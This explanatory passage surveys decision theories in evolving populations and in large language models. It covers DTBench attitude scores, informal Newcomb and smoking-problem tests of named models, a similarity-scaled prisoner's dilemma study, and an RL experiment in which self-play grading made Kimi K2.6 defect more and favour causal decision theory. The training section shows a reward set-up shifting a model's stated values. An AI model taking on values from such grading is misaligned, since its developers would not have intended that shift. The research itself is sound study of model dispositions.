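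### Decision theories in an evolving population

Evolution also selects behaviour by its results. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) describes a program in which functional decision theory competes directly with its rivals. Topper also reports that the theory does well on classical game theory problems. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Topper treats utility as the final test of a decision theory.

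The outcome of any such contest depends heavily on what the agents know about one another. Suppose a share q of agents follow functional decision theory and the rest follow causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs to play Yudkowsky and Soares's twins game, and leave offspring in proportion to their winnings. If all agents can recognise each other's theories, functional agents cooperate with each other and defect against causal agents.

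- Functional agents average $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q)
- Causal agents average $1,000

The functional agents do better however few they are, and they take over.

Now suppose agents cannot see each other's theories. A functional agent assumes that all the other functional agents will do as it does, so it cooperates if q is above 0.001. It averages $1,000,000q, but the causal agents average $1,000,000q + $1,000, because they also profit from the cooperators. The causal agents spread until functional agents are so rare that they defect too. Dai had this situation in mind when he argued that a lone defector among cooperators would win. An evolutionary victory for either theory therefore reflects the particular environment as well as the theory.

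### What language models say

Large language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including many of the arguments about Newcomb's problem. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a set of questions that tests separately whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends and which recommendations it favours. The second part has 130 questions, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. An answer can agree with the evidential rule only, the causal rule only, both or neither. The main result, as summarised in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, is that models with better scores on decision theory and on general ability were also more likely to one-box.

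*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

These scores don't show that the models accept the evidential rule, because functional decision theory gives the same answer to most of the questions. In the Kimi post's experiments, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct.

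An informal test from early 2026 supports the same conclusion. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, were asked for their personal answers to several puzzles. All seven one-boxed and took the thirder position on Sleeping Beauty. The six that answered the smoking problem chose to smoke, although Kimi K2.5 had little confidence in its answer. One-boxing and smoking together are consistent with functional decision theory, but also with evidential decision theory for an agent who thinks the desire to smoke already reveals the gene.

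The author then cut the million to $1,001. With that prize, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy and calculated $990.99 for one-boxing and $1,010.01 for two-boxing. Grok got about the same figures but still one-boxed. The test used only a few conversations, some of them from an account with saved preferences, so it is weak evidence about any single model. But Grok's answer suggests that a model's verdict on a famous puzzle does not always follow from its calculation.

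### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten choices at each similarity level.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even when told the other player was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so in 70% of its choices, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

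The researchers also used another model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the written reasoning. The players mostly aimed to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the combined payoff. As similarity rose, they argued more often that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

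The paper turns this reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. Let b be the probability that the other player also switches if you do. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Starting from mutual cooperation, switching to defection gives you an expected payoff of 0 × b + 2(1 − b), so cooperation is stable if b is at least 0.5. At b = 0 the definition reduces to the standard one in game theory, in which each player changes strategy alone. At b = 1 the players must choose the best policy they can share, as Yudkowsky and Soares's twins do.

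The wording of the prompts probably accounts for some of this cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise, which a model tracking logical dependence should ignore. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities.

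### Training that rewards defection

The Kimi experiment, also from 2026, relates a model's actions to its statements. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1 as above. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. Each attempt's grade was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

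Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07. A defector averages 16/15 ≈ 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though the model would get 1 by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting. We would expect this from Bell and colleagues' theorem, because when a policy plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, it is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by changing alone.

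After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential only to causal only, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, the model never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18. It never agreed, before or after training, that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. But the model kept most of its evidential answers, with a net loss of about 32%.

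The experimenters chose a simple set-up that would produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how strong the effect is in commercial training. It also depends on how attempts are graded. If the agent had faced an opponent that made the same choice on each attempt, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and the same method would have reinforced cooperation.
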